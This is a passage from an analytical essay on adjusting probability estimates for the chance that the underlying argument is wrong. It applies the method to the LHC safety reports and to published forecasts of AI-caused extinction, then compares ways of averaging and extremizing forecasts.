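Safety reports get more scrutiny than ordinary papers, so their failure rate could be lower. But high stakes don't always prevent mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had left out the decay of lithium-7, which supplied most of the extra energy, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Sometimes the mistake is in a theory that everyone accepts. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't account for heat from radioactivity,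 which nobody yet knew about. Other mistakes are trivial, such as the misstated probabilities in different versions of the strangelet analysis, which may have been typing errors.

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues assumed a failure rate of only one in 10,000, which they considered generous. They then asked how low the fallback would have to be for the experiment to be worth the risk. The world population was about 6.5 billion, so if society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the risk were zero whenever the safety argument was sound, that would require:

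fallback < (1.5 × 10⁻⁷) ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 0.15%

Both the failure rate and the limit on deaths were illustrations. Ord and colleagues didn't give their own fallback, and wrote that people have "very little idea" what it should be. They argued only that putting it below 0.15% without a substantive reason would be overconfident. So they concluded that the safety report shouldn't be the last word, and that people from outside physics should help estimate the missing numbers. They did not conclude that the LHC was likely to destroy the Earth, or even that the risk was above 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

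A physicist could probably have given a reason for a lower fallback. A strangelet disaster, for example, requires that strange matter be more stable than ordinary matter, that colliders be able to produce the dangerous kind, and that the resulting clump react with its surroundings. But that reasoning is another argument, which also has some chance of being wrong.

Adding arguments can still help a lot if they fail for different reasons. Giddings and Mangano's analysis had three layers. They first argued that any black hole would evaporate quickly. If that was wrong, black holes that didn't evaporate should also keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If that was wrong too, either a black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or cosmic rays would have made similar black holes that destroyed dense stars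 astronomers can still see. If each layer independently had a one in a hundred chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a million. But one mistake in basic physics could undermine more than one layer, so the true figure would be higher.

Ord and colleagues also recommend independent replication and having one team try to show that an experiment is dangerous while another assesses the risk objectively. They think such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

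### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Scott Alexander made much the same distinction in a 2010 blog post. He imagined an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That figure is the confidence *inside* the argument. Someone who knew nothing else about the election should be much less confident, because people build bad models and write faulty software far more often than one time in a billion. Their confidence *outside* the argument has to allow for such errors, and it is the corrected estimate in the formula.

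An estimate needs correcting even though a flawed argument could overstate a risk as easily as understate it. Alexander rejects the idea that these errors cancel out, because they can differ greatly in size when the probability is very small. An estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, but it can be too low by almost 100 percentage points.

In the formula, the errors cancel only if the fallback equals the estimate. That is plausible when a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning, since someone with no model might also say 50%. For a risk of one in a billion, it would mean that finding a fatal flaw in the safety argument shouldn't raise your estimate of the risk.

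Sometimes that is the right reaction, because there is plenty of other evidence. *Probing the Improbable* borrows an example from Yudkowsky, who noted that running a lottery requires people to correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. If you found a mistake in one calculation of a ticket's chances, you would still know roughly how many tickets there were and how many people had won before. A tiny probability can therefore be reasonable if it doesn't depend on a single untested argument.

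The argument for correcting estimates could itself be wrong. Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts a risk at 10⁻⁹, which their method would raise to 10⁻⁶. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the method is flawed and the report's figure should stand:

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

Even someone who thinks the correction is probably a mistake should therefore raise the report's figure a hundredfold.

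### Whether the correction inflates every imaginable disaster

Any argument that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world has some chance of being wrong. If that chance were enough to make the risk serious, people could hardly do anything. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks balance and needn't affect anyone's decision. This is a good answer about whether to drop the pencil, but it doesn't show that either probability is small.

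David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, develops a more serious version of the objection in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). He is criticising a defence of longtermism, the view that influencing the far future should be a major moral priority. Many longtermists rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low for a very long time. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), Chappell drew on Ord and colleagues to argue that this hypothesis doesn't need to be likely, because so many future lives are at stake that even a 1% chance of it being true makes preventing extinction enormously valuable in expectation.

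Thorstad thinks 1% is far too much to grant without evidence, because anyone can invent a hypothesis with huge stakes. His example is the "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The probabilities of hypotheses that can't be true together can't add up to more than 100%, so when there are many of them, most must be very improbable. In his view, a strong claim about the long-term future should start with a very low probability, and its supporters must argue for a higher one. He adds that the 1% can't be granted repeatedly. If a case depends on twelve independent claims, each with a 1% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 10⁻²⁴.

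The objection is correct if people use the same fallback for everything. If someone gives every argument against a disaster a 1% chance of failing and always uses a fallback of 1%, every disaster gets a probability of at least one in 10,000. If they named 10,001 ways for the world to end, only one of which could happen, the probabilities would add up to more than 100%.

The best reply is that each disaster needs its own fallback probability, for use if the argument against it is wrong. The fallback for the time of carols should be tiny, because there is no evidence for it and no plausible way it could happen. Even a high chance that the argument is wrong then adds almost nothing to the estimate. If the argument did turn out to be bad, you would have no more reason to expect the time of carols than before you heard the argument.

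Chappell largely accepts this. In a comment under Thorstad's post, he calls the time of carols much less credible than the time of perils and says his 1% only illustrated how expected value works. In a note to *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, he accepts that people can reasonably give a claim a vanishingly low probability, and that they can disagree about which claims deserve one.

This reply concedes Thorstad's point that a reassuring argument's chance of being wrong can't by itself make a risk serious. Somebody also has to give evidence for the fallback, and that evidence must still hold if the argument fails.

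Such evidence is hard to find. In an earlier post, *X-risk agnosticism*, Chappell divided his confidence among several ways of estimating existential risk, including humanity's record of survival, the views of experts, and what happened to earlier human species when more intelligent competitors arrived. He considered anything from about 0.1% to 5% reasonable for the risk from all causes this century, but admitted that these were "basically made-up numbers". When a reader of *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, asked why its author chose a probability of 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that it was a subjective judgement.

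Uncertainty about the fallback matters most for the smallest estimates. When an estimate is close to zero, the corrected figure is roughly the failure rate times the fallback, so a fallback that could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5% gives the corrected figure a fiftyfold range.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that worries about tiny probabilities don't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are much higher. That is true of most published estimates, but it doesn't answer Thorstad, who thinks the arguments behind the high ones are weak. Still, people have given detailed arguments for expecting an AI catastrophe, whereas nobody has ever defended the time of carols. A sceptic who rejects one of those arguments still has to decide how much the others are worth.

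## Which published estimates the correction moves

The model-uncertainty correction needs only a failure rate and a fallback, so anyone can apply it to any published estimate of AI risk. If both are 10%, the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rises from 0.38% to about 1.34%:

0.9 × 0.38% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.342%

The table applies the same correction to seven estimates, then varies the correction's inputs, all of which are invented. The lowest estimate, one in a million (0.0001%), is close to the 5th percentile of the XPT's answers. The XPT's AI experts gave 3%, Carlsmith and the median ESPAI researcher gave 5%, and the summit attendees gave 25%. Yudkowsky's figure is at least 95%, and one of the two figures in circulation for Yampolskiy is 99.9%.

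| Failure rate and fallback | 0.0001% | 0.38% | 3% | 5% | 25% | 95% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 1.0% | 1.34% | 3.7% | 5.5% | 23.5% | 86.5% | 90.9% |
| 10% and 1% | 0.1% | 0.44% | 2.8% | 4.6% | 22.6% | 85.6% | 90.0% |
| 30% and 10% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 6.5% | 20.5% | 69.5% | 72.9% |

The correction moves the highest estimates most in percentage points. In the first row, 99.9% falls by 9 points and 95% by 8.5, while no estimate rises by more than one point. Relative to their original size, the smallest estimates change most. One in a million becomes 10,000 times as large and 0.38% becomes 3.5 times as large, while 95% shrinks by less than a tenth. Estimates near the fallback hardly move on either measure.

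Ord and his co-authors expected this in *Probing the Improbable*. They wrote that allowing for error might double an estimate of 0.001% but would only raise one of 10% to 10.001%, and that extremely high estimates should fall for the same reason that extremely low ones rise. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.9%, the correction raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 9.1%, about 90 times as high.

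The fallback affects low estimates much more than high ones. Lowering it from 10% to 1% cuts the corrected value of a one-in-a-million estimate to a tenth, but lowers a corrected value of 86.5% by less than a percentage point. For estimates in between, the fallback can determine whether the correction raises or lowers them, as with 5%, which rises if the fallback is 10% but falls if it is 1%.

### The same correction for everyone

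If every forecaster gets a 10% failure rate and a 10% fallback, the correction multiplies each answer by 0.9 and adds one percentage point. The answers stay in the same order, so correcting all 88 superforecasters' answers and then taking the median gives the same 1.34% as correcting the median directly. Correcting each answer before averaging likewise gives the same result as correcting the mean. ESPAI's mean of 16.2% becomes 15.6%, and the mean of the XPT's pooled answers, about 9%, barely changes because it is close to the fallback.

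The correction shrinks percentage-point gaps between estimates by a tenth, but it shrinks the ratios between small estimates much more. The XPT's AI experts gave extinction about eight times the probability that superforecasters gave it, and the correction reduces that ratio to less than three.

The ranking can change only if some arguments are less reliable than others. For example, with a failure rate of 30% and a fallback of 10%, an estimate of 95% drops to 69.5%, which is below Critch's 80% if that figure needs no correction.

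The correction greatly narrows the widest range in the data, which comes from the XPT's pooled answers. Their 5th percentile was 0.000094% (9.4 × 10⁻⁷ as a fraction), and their 95th was about 37%. With both inputs at 10%, these become 1.0% and 34%, so the ratio between them falls from roughly 400,000 to 34. Misreading the fraction as a percentage would make the original ratio a hundred times larger but leave the corrected ratio at 34, because nearly all of the corrected lower figure is the one percentage point that the correction adds. The seven answers of exactly zero also become 1%. With a fallback of 1% instead of 10%, the corrected ratio would be about 335.

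The correction replaces every very low answer with the product of two invented numbers, so it doesn't show that the forecasters agree more than they seemed to.

### Which estimates could already include the doubt

Forecasters rarely say whether they have already allowed for a mistake, but the number itself provides a partial check.

Suppose a forecaster has already allowed for a 10% failure rate and a 10% fallback. The possibility of a mistake alone then contributes one percentage point, so the final answer can't be below 1%. There is also a ceiling. In the 10% of cases where the argument fails, humanity has a 90% chance of survival, so the answer can't be above 91%. The same reasoning gives the highest failure rate that each estimate could already include:

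| Fallback | 0.0001% | 0.38% | 3% | 5% | 25% | 95% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 3.8% | 30% | 50% | 83% | 5.6% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 38% | 98% | 96% | 76% | 5.1% | 0.10% |

Estimates between 3% and 25% could include a large allowance for the forecaster's argument being wrong, but readers can't tell from the number alone. Extreme estimates leave less room for that allowance. A forecaster who gives one in a million, but would give 1% if their argument were wrong, can be allowing at most a one in 10,000 chance that it is. Ord and colleagues thought that many scientific arguments fail more than ten times as often as that.

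The clearest candidates for correction are tiny figures and zeros that depend on one argument. Ord and colleagues treat zero as a special case. An argument that a disaster is impossible shows only that it is impossible if the argument is right, so there could still be a real risk.

A low estimate needs much less correction when it rests on several independent arguments, each sufficient on its own. Suppose a superforecaster has three such arguments that extinction is unlikely, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. All three would fail only one time in a thousand, so with a fallback of 10% the estimate would rise from 0.38% to just 0.39%. Real arguments are unlikely to be fully independent, though. A forecaster might expect armies to stop an AI and people in remote places to survive it, but an AI capable enough to defeat the armies might also be able to find those people, so one mistake about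 its abilities could undermine both arguments.

The correction also applies to estimates calculated by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps, because the product leaves out the chance that the list of steps is wrong. With a 10% chance that the list is wrong and a 10% fallback probability of catastrophe, the estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers change from 0.00002% to 1.0% for Thorstad, from 0.4% to 1.4% for Garfinkel, from 30% to 28% for Lifland, and from above 77% to about 70% for Soares. This reduces the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest from nearly four million to 70. Thorstad would presumably reject the fallback, since he thinks strong claims about the long-term future should start with very low probabilities.

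The correction also settles a small puzzle about Fodor's estimate, which one source records as 0.05% and another as 0.0005%. Both become 1.0%.

The correction can apply to a near-certain estimate when it depends on a single chain of reasoning, as Yudkowsky's largely does. If training gives AI systems roughly the goals that developers want, most of his case fails. A pessimist could reply that building something much smarter than people would be dangerous even if this argument failed. If the probability of catastrophe in that case were 50%, a 10% chance that the argument fails would lower a 95% estimate only to 90.5%.

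### Doubts in the forecasters' own words

Each XPT team summarised its members' reasoning, and Hadshar quotes the summaries at length, so there is some written evidence of which doubts the forecasters included in their estimates.

The teams expressed plenty of doubt, much of it about the case for expecting advanced AI soon. One team wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had a record of extreme optimism, and that readers should treat their predictions, like all expert forecasts, sceptically. Another thought the field had no real experts and concluded that the views of people who expect artificial general intelligence soon deserve less weight. In effect, these forecasters had corrected for doubt about someone else's argument by moving towards a low fallback estimate.

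The forecasters were less explicit about how their own reassurance might fail. Several teams argued that killing nearly everyone would be difficult. The XPT counted an outcome as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived, and one team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about 10,000 in uncontacted tribes. Another team recorded the objection that a superhuman AI could develop technologies nobody has thought of yet, but none of the passages about the difficulty of killing everyone gives a probability that the reasoning is mistaken.

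The superforecasters' other answers limit how much that particular mistake could matter. If killing everyone turned out to be easy, their probability of extinction could still hardly exceed their probability of catastrophe, which was 2.13%. (A slow extinction, in which fewer than 10% of people died in any five years, would be an exception.) With a 10% chance that the argument about remote survivors is wrong:

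0.9 × 0.38% + 0.1 × 2.13% ≈ 0.56%

This correction treats the two medians as one person's beliefs, but it is better founded than the one that produced 1.34%, because the fallback comes from the same forecasters and applies to a specific mistake.

Double counting is clearest for the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps. Suppose they thought the risk was 20% if the worried group's argument was sound and zero otherwise. Their final answer of 0.12% would then mean that they gave the argument a 99.4% chance of failing. Correcting 0.12% with both inputs at 10% would raise it to 1.1%, about nine times as high, and would undo part of a discount they had made deliberately. However, the sceptics could have doubted the worried group's argument without doubting their own reasons for calm. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that many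 participants on both sides weren't claiming to make confident predictions of distant events, but this doesn't show how far their estimates allow for that uncertainty.

Carlsmith's 5% estimate is a mixed case. He multiplied probabilities to get it, which would normally make it eligible for the correction, but he had tried to include his general doubts in those probabilities. He was skeptical of detailed visions of the future and of how worried his own circle was, and both doubts are reasons to think the risk is lower than his argument alone implies.

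Carlsmith also hinted at his fallback. He wrote that he would feel "a *lot* less worried", at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one or more premises were false. By his figures, the chance that at least one is false is about 95%. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases, which implies a 1% to 2% risk in them. Using that as the fallback, with a failure rate of 10%, gives 4.6% to 4.7%.

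The match isn't exact, because Carlsmith had already allowed for a 60% chance that the alignment premise is false, so finding it false wouldn't show a mistake in his argument. A mistake would be giving the premise 40% when the evidence supports 10% or 80%, and we can't tell from his remarks what he would believe after discovering one. About a year later, he raised his own estimate to above 10%, a change at least ten times as large as the half-point correction in the first table.

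### Where the fallback comes from

A fallback of 10% could come from Ord's estimate, the bottom of Hinton's range, or the figure on which the language models Kauk studied converge. But taking the fallback from other people's estimates turns the correction into deference. Each forecaster gives 90% of the weight to their own estimate and the rest to someone else's, so the result depends on whose they choose. The superforecasters' 0.38% rises to 0.64% if the fallback is the AI experts' 3%, and to 2.8% if it is the summit attendees' 25%.

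The XPT's participants had spent months reading each other's arguments, so a superforecaster who still answered 0.38% had already decided how much weight the AI experts deserved. Anyone who corrects that answer towards the experts overrules that decision. Deference can still be reasonable, and Hinton openly deferred when he moved from above 50% to a range of 10% to 20%.

Other people's estimates may also depend on the argument that the correction assumes has failed. If the AI experts believe 3% for much the same reasons that Carlsmith believes 5%, a flaw in those reasons should lower both numbers, and 3% is too high a fallback for him. The same problem affects the language models' estimates, because most of them give loss of control as the main cause.

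Small differences between sources matter less. Kauk found that the odds implied by Chinese developers' models were about 1.25 times those implied by American ones. Applied to a 10% estimate, that ratio adds roughly two percentage points, which would change a corrected estimate by 0.2 points if the failure rate were 10%.

Past technologies suggest a lower fallback. None has wiped out humanity, so the observed frequency is zero, and turning zero into a usable probability requires another assumption. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard method, gives an event that has not happened in *n* trials a probability of 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) on the next one. The fallback would be 1% if 98 earlier technologies were comparable to AI, and 0.1% if 998 were. Nobody knows how to count the comparable technologies. The record is also biased in the same way as the evidence that particle colliders are safe, because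 no one would be around to count if an earlier technology had killed everyone.

The fallback could instead be a forecast for a dangerous technology that already exists. The XPT's superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 0.074% chance of causing extinction by 2100. With that figure as the fallback and a failure rate of 10%, their estimate for AI falls from 0.38% to 0.35%, and Carlsmith's falls from 5% to 4.5%. An estimate of one in a million (0.0001%) still rises, but only to about 0.0075%.

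The fallback has to cover the same outcome as the estimate. The superforecasters gave nuclear catastrophe a 4% chance by 2100, much higher than their figure for nuclear extinction. If that 4% is the fallback, their estimate for AI catastrophe rises from 2.13% to 2.3%. Using their nuclear forecasts as fallbacks therefore lowers their estimate for AI extinction and raises their estimate for AI catastrophe.

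The fallback must also cover the same period as the published estimate. The superforecasters gave one in a million for extinction by 2030. A 10% fallback for 2023 to 2100, spread evenly, comes to only about 1.1% for the first eight years. With a failure rate of 10%, the corrected figure for 2030 is 0.11% rather than the 1.0% in the first table. For the same reason, a fallback for the whole century is too high for Hubinger's ten-year estimate.

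Choosing a comparison also brings back the original disagreement. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried participants started from what has happened to less intelligent species. If the sceptics choose the nuclear figure of 0.074% and the worried group chooses 50%, the same 10% failure rate leaves the sceptics' estimate at about 0.12% and raises the worried group's from 20% to 23%. The ratio between the estimates grows from 167 to about 200, even though both groups have admitted that they might be wrong.

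### Whether 10% is a reasonable failure rate

Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them got the scrutiny that leading journals get. Arguments about AI probably fail more often. One way to estimate how much more is to follow *Probing the Improbable* and split an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

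Carlsmith's argument combines a theory of how intelligent systems come to seek power, a model consisting of six premises with their probabilities, and a calculation that multiplies those probabilities, which anyone can check. If the theory and the model each had an 85% chance of being adequate, and the arithmetic were almost certainly right, the chance that at least one of the three fails would be about 28%. The 85% figures are guesses, but a failure rate near 30% is easier to defend for this kind of argument than one near 1%.

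Forecasters' mistakes about AI progress are more direct evidence. On the four AI tests that the Forecasting Research Institute graded, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. If the four results count as one piece of evidence, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the separate probabilities would raise that ratio to about 65 to 1. They are far from independent, so the correct ratio is probably closer to 2.5 to 1.

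Some XPT teams had discounted predictions of advanced AI because earlier ones had come true late or not at all. The test results are a reason to doubt low estimates that depend on slow progress and to raise them.

But the right fallback for this mistake is the probability the forecasters would give if they knew that advanced AI was coming, which was 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the AI experts. So even if the superforecasters were certainly wrong about timing, their estimate would be only about 1%, and that includes extinction from causes other than AI. It would reach 3.3%, as in the last row of the first table, only if they were also wrong about the danger.

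Mistakes about speed give much less reason to correct the highest estimates, since most pessimists expected fast progress. The forecasts of cheap hydrogen and carbon capture were wrong in the opposite direction. Together, the two sets of mistakes suggest that people are bad at forecasting technology. That would justify assuming that confident predictions of disaster fail more often too, but it wouldn't show whether the AI predictions are too high or too low.

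### Averaging probabilities and averaging odds

The correction is a weighted average of two probabilities, and forecasters disagree about how to average probabilities. The simplest way is to add them up and divide by how many there are. Another is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the odds and taking the root. *Average probabilities, not log odds* compares the two methods for experts who say 1% and 10%. The ordinary average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%.

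The difference is much larger for extreme estimates. The ordinary average of one in a million and 95% is 47.5%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 0.43%. Using the geometric mean of the odds would also remove most of the correction's effect on tiny estimates. If an estimate of one in a million gets nine times the weight of a 10% fallback, the result is about three in a million, compared with 1.0% from averaging the probabilities.

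The correction should use the ordinary average, because an argument can't be both sound and unsound. *Average probabilities, not log odds* likewise recommends averaging experts' probabilities if you think one of them is roughly right but don't know which.

The post also shows that averaging odds can give inconsistent answers. Suppose three forecasters consider extinction, disempowerment that people survive, and neither. Each gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging their odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, although one of the three must happen.

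Even so, averaging odds often works better than averaging probabilities for combining forecasts from people who have each weighed all the evidence. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* compares the methods on 899 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, giving recent forecasts more weight. Averaging odds had a logarithmic error of 0.370, compared with 0.392 for averaging probabilities, where lower is better. But about 36% of the events in those questions happened, so the test provides little evidence about probabilities near one in a million.

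### Pushing averaged forecasts outward

Some forecasters argue for extremizing, which means moving a group's average away from a starting point rather than towards it. Each forecaster has only part of the evidence, so each is more cautious than someone who had all of it would be. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts start at 10%, find independent evidence and both move to 25%. Someone who combined their evidence should arrive at 50%.

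The result of combining estimates depends heavily on the probability each group started from. If two groups with independent evidence both say 5%, their combined evidence would justify about 73% if both started at 0.1%, but about 2.4% if both started at 10%. Groups estimating AI risk have mostly read the same arguments, so their evidence shouldn't be treated as independent, but the example shows that an average means little without a baseline.

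A more cautious method comes from Neyman and Roughgarden's *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021). They looked for a rule that would perform well even if an adversary chose how the evidence was distributed among the experts, as long as each additional expert added less than the one before. They found that extremizing by the right amount beats plain averaging when the baseline is known. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* adapts their result to odds:

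new odds = baseline odds × (average odds ÷ baseline odds)^1.73

The exponent of 1.73 is for large groups. For a group average of 5%, the formula gives 14.9% with a baseline of 1%, 3.0% with a baseline of 10%, and 0.6% with a baseline of 50%. If the baseline and the fallback are the same number, the correction always moves an estimate toward that number and extremizing moves it away. If both are 10%, the correction raises 5% to 5.5%, while extremizing lowers it to 3.0%.

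The correction assumes that an estimate contains too little doubt, which is plausible for a calculated product or a near-certainty that rests on one argument. Extremizing instead assumes that each forecaster has doubts that the others' evidence could remove. That fault is more plausible for a median of forecasters who researched a question separately.

On the Metaculus questions, extremizing reduced the error from 0.370 to 0.340 with a baseline of 36%, the share of events that happened. That baseline came from the results themselves, so the 0.340 figure somewhat overstates the improvement. With a neutral baseline of 50%, the error was 0.351. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), explains that the stronger guarantee for extremizing depends on knowing the baseline, and for human extinction there is no past frequency to supply one.

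One of the paper's authors also suspects that extremizing makes less sense when forecasters agree closely, because they probably have the same information. That is a good reason not to extremize the 10% from Kauk's 241 language models.
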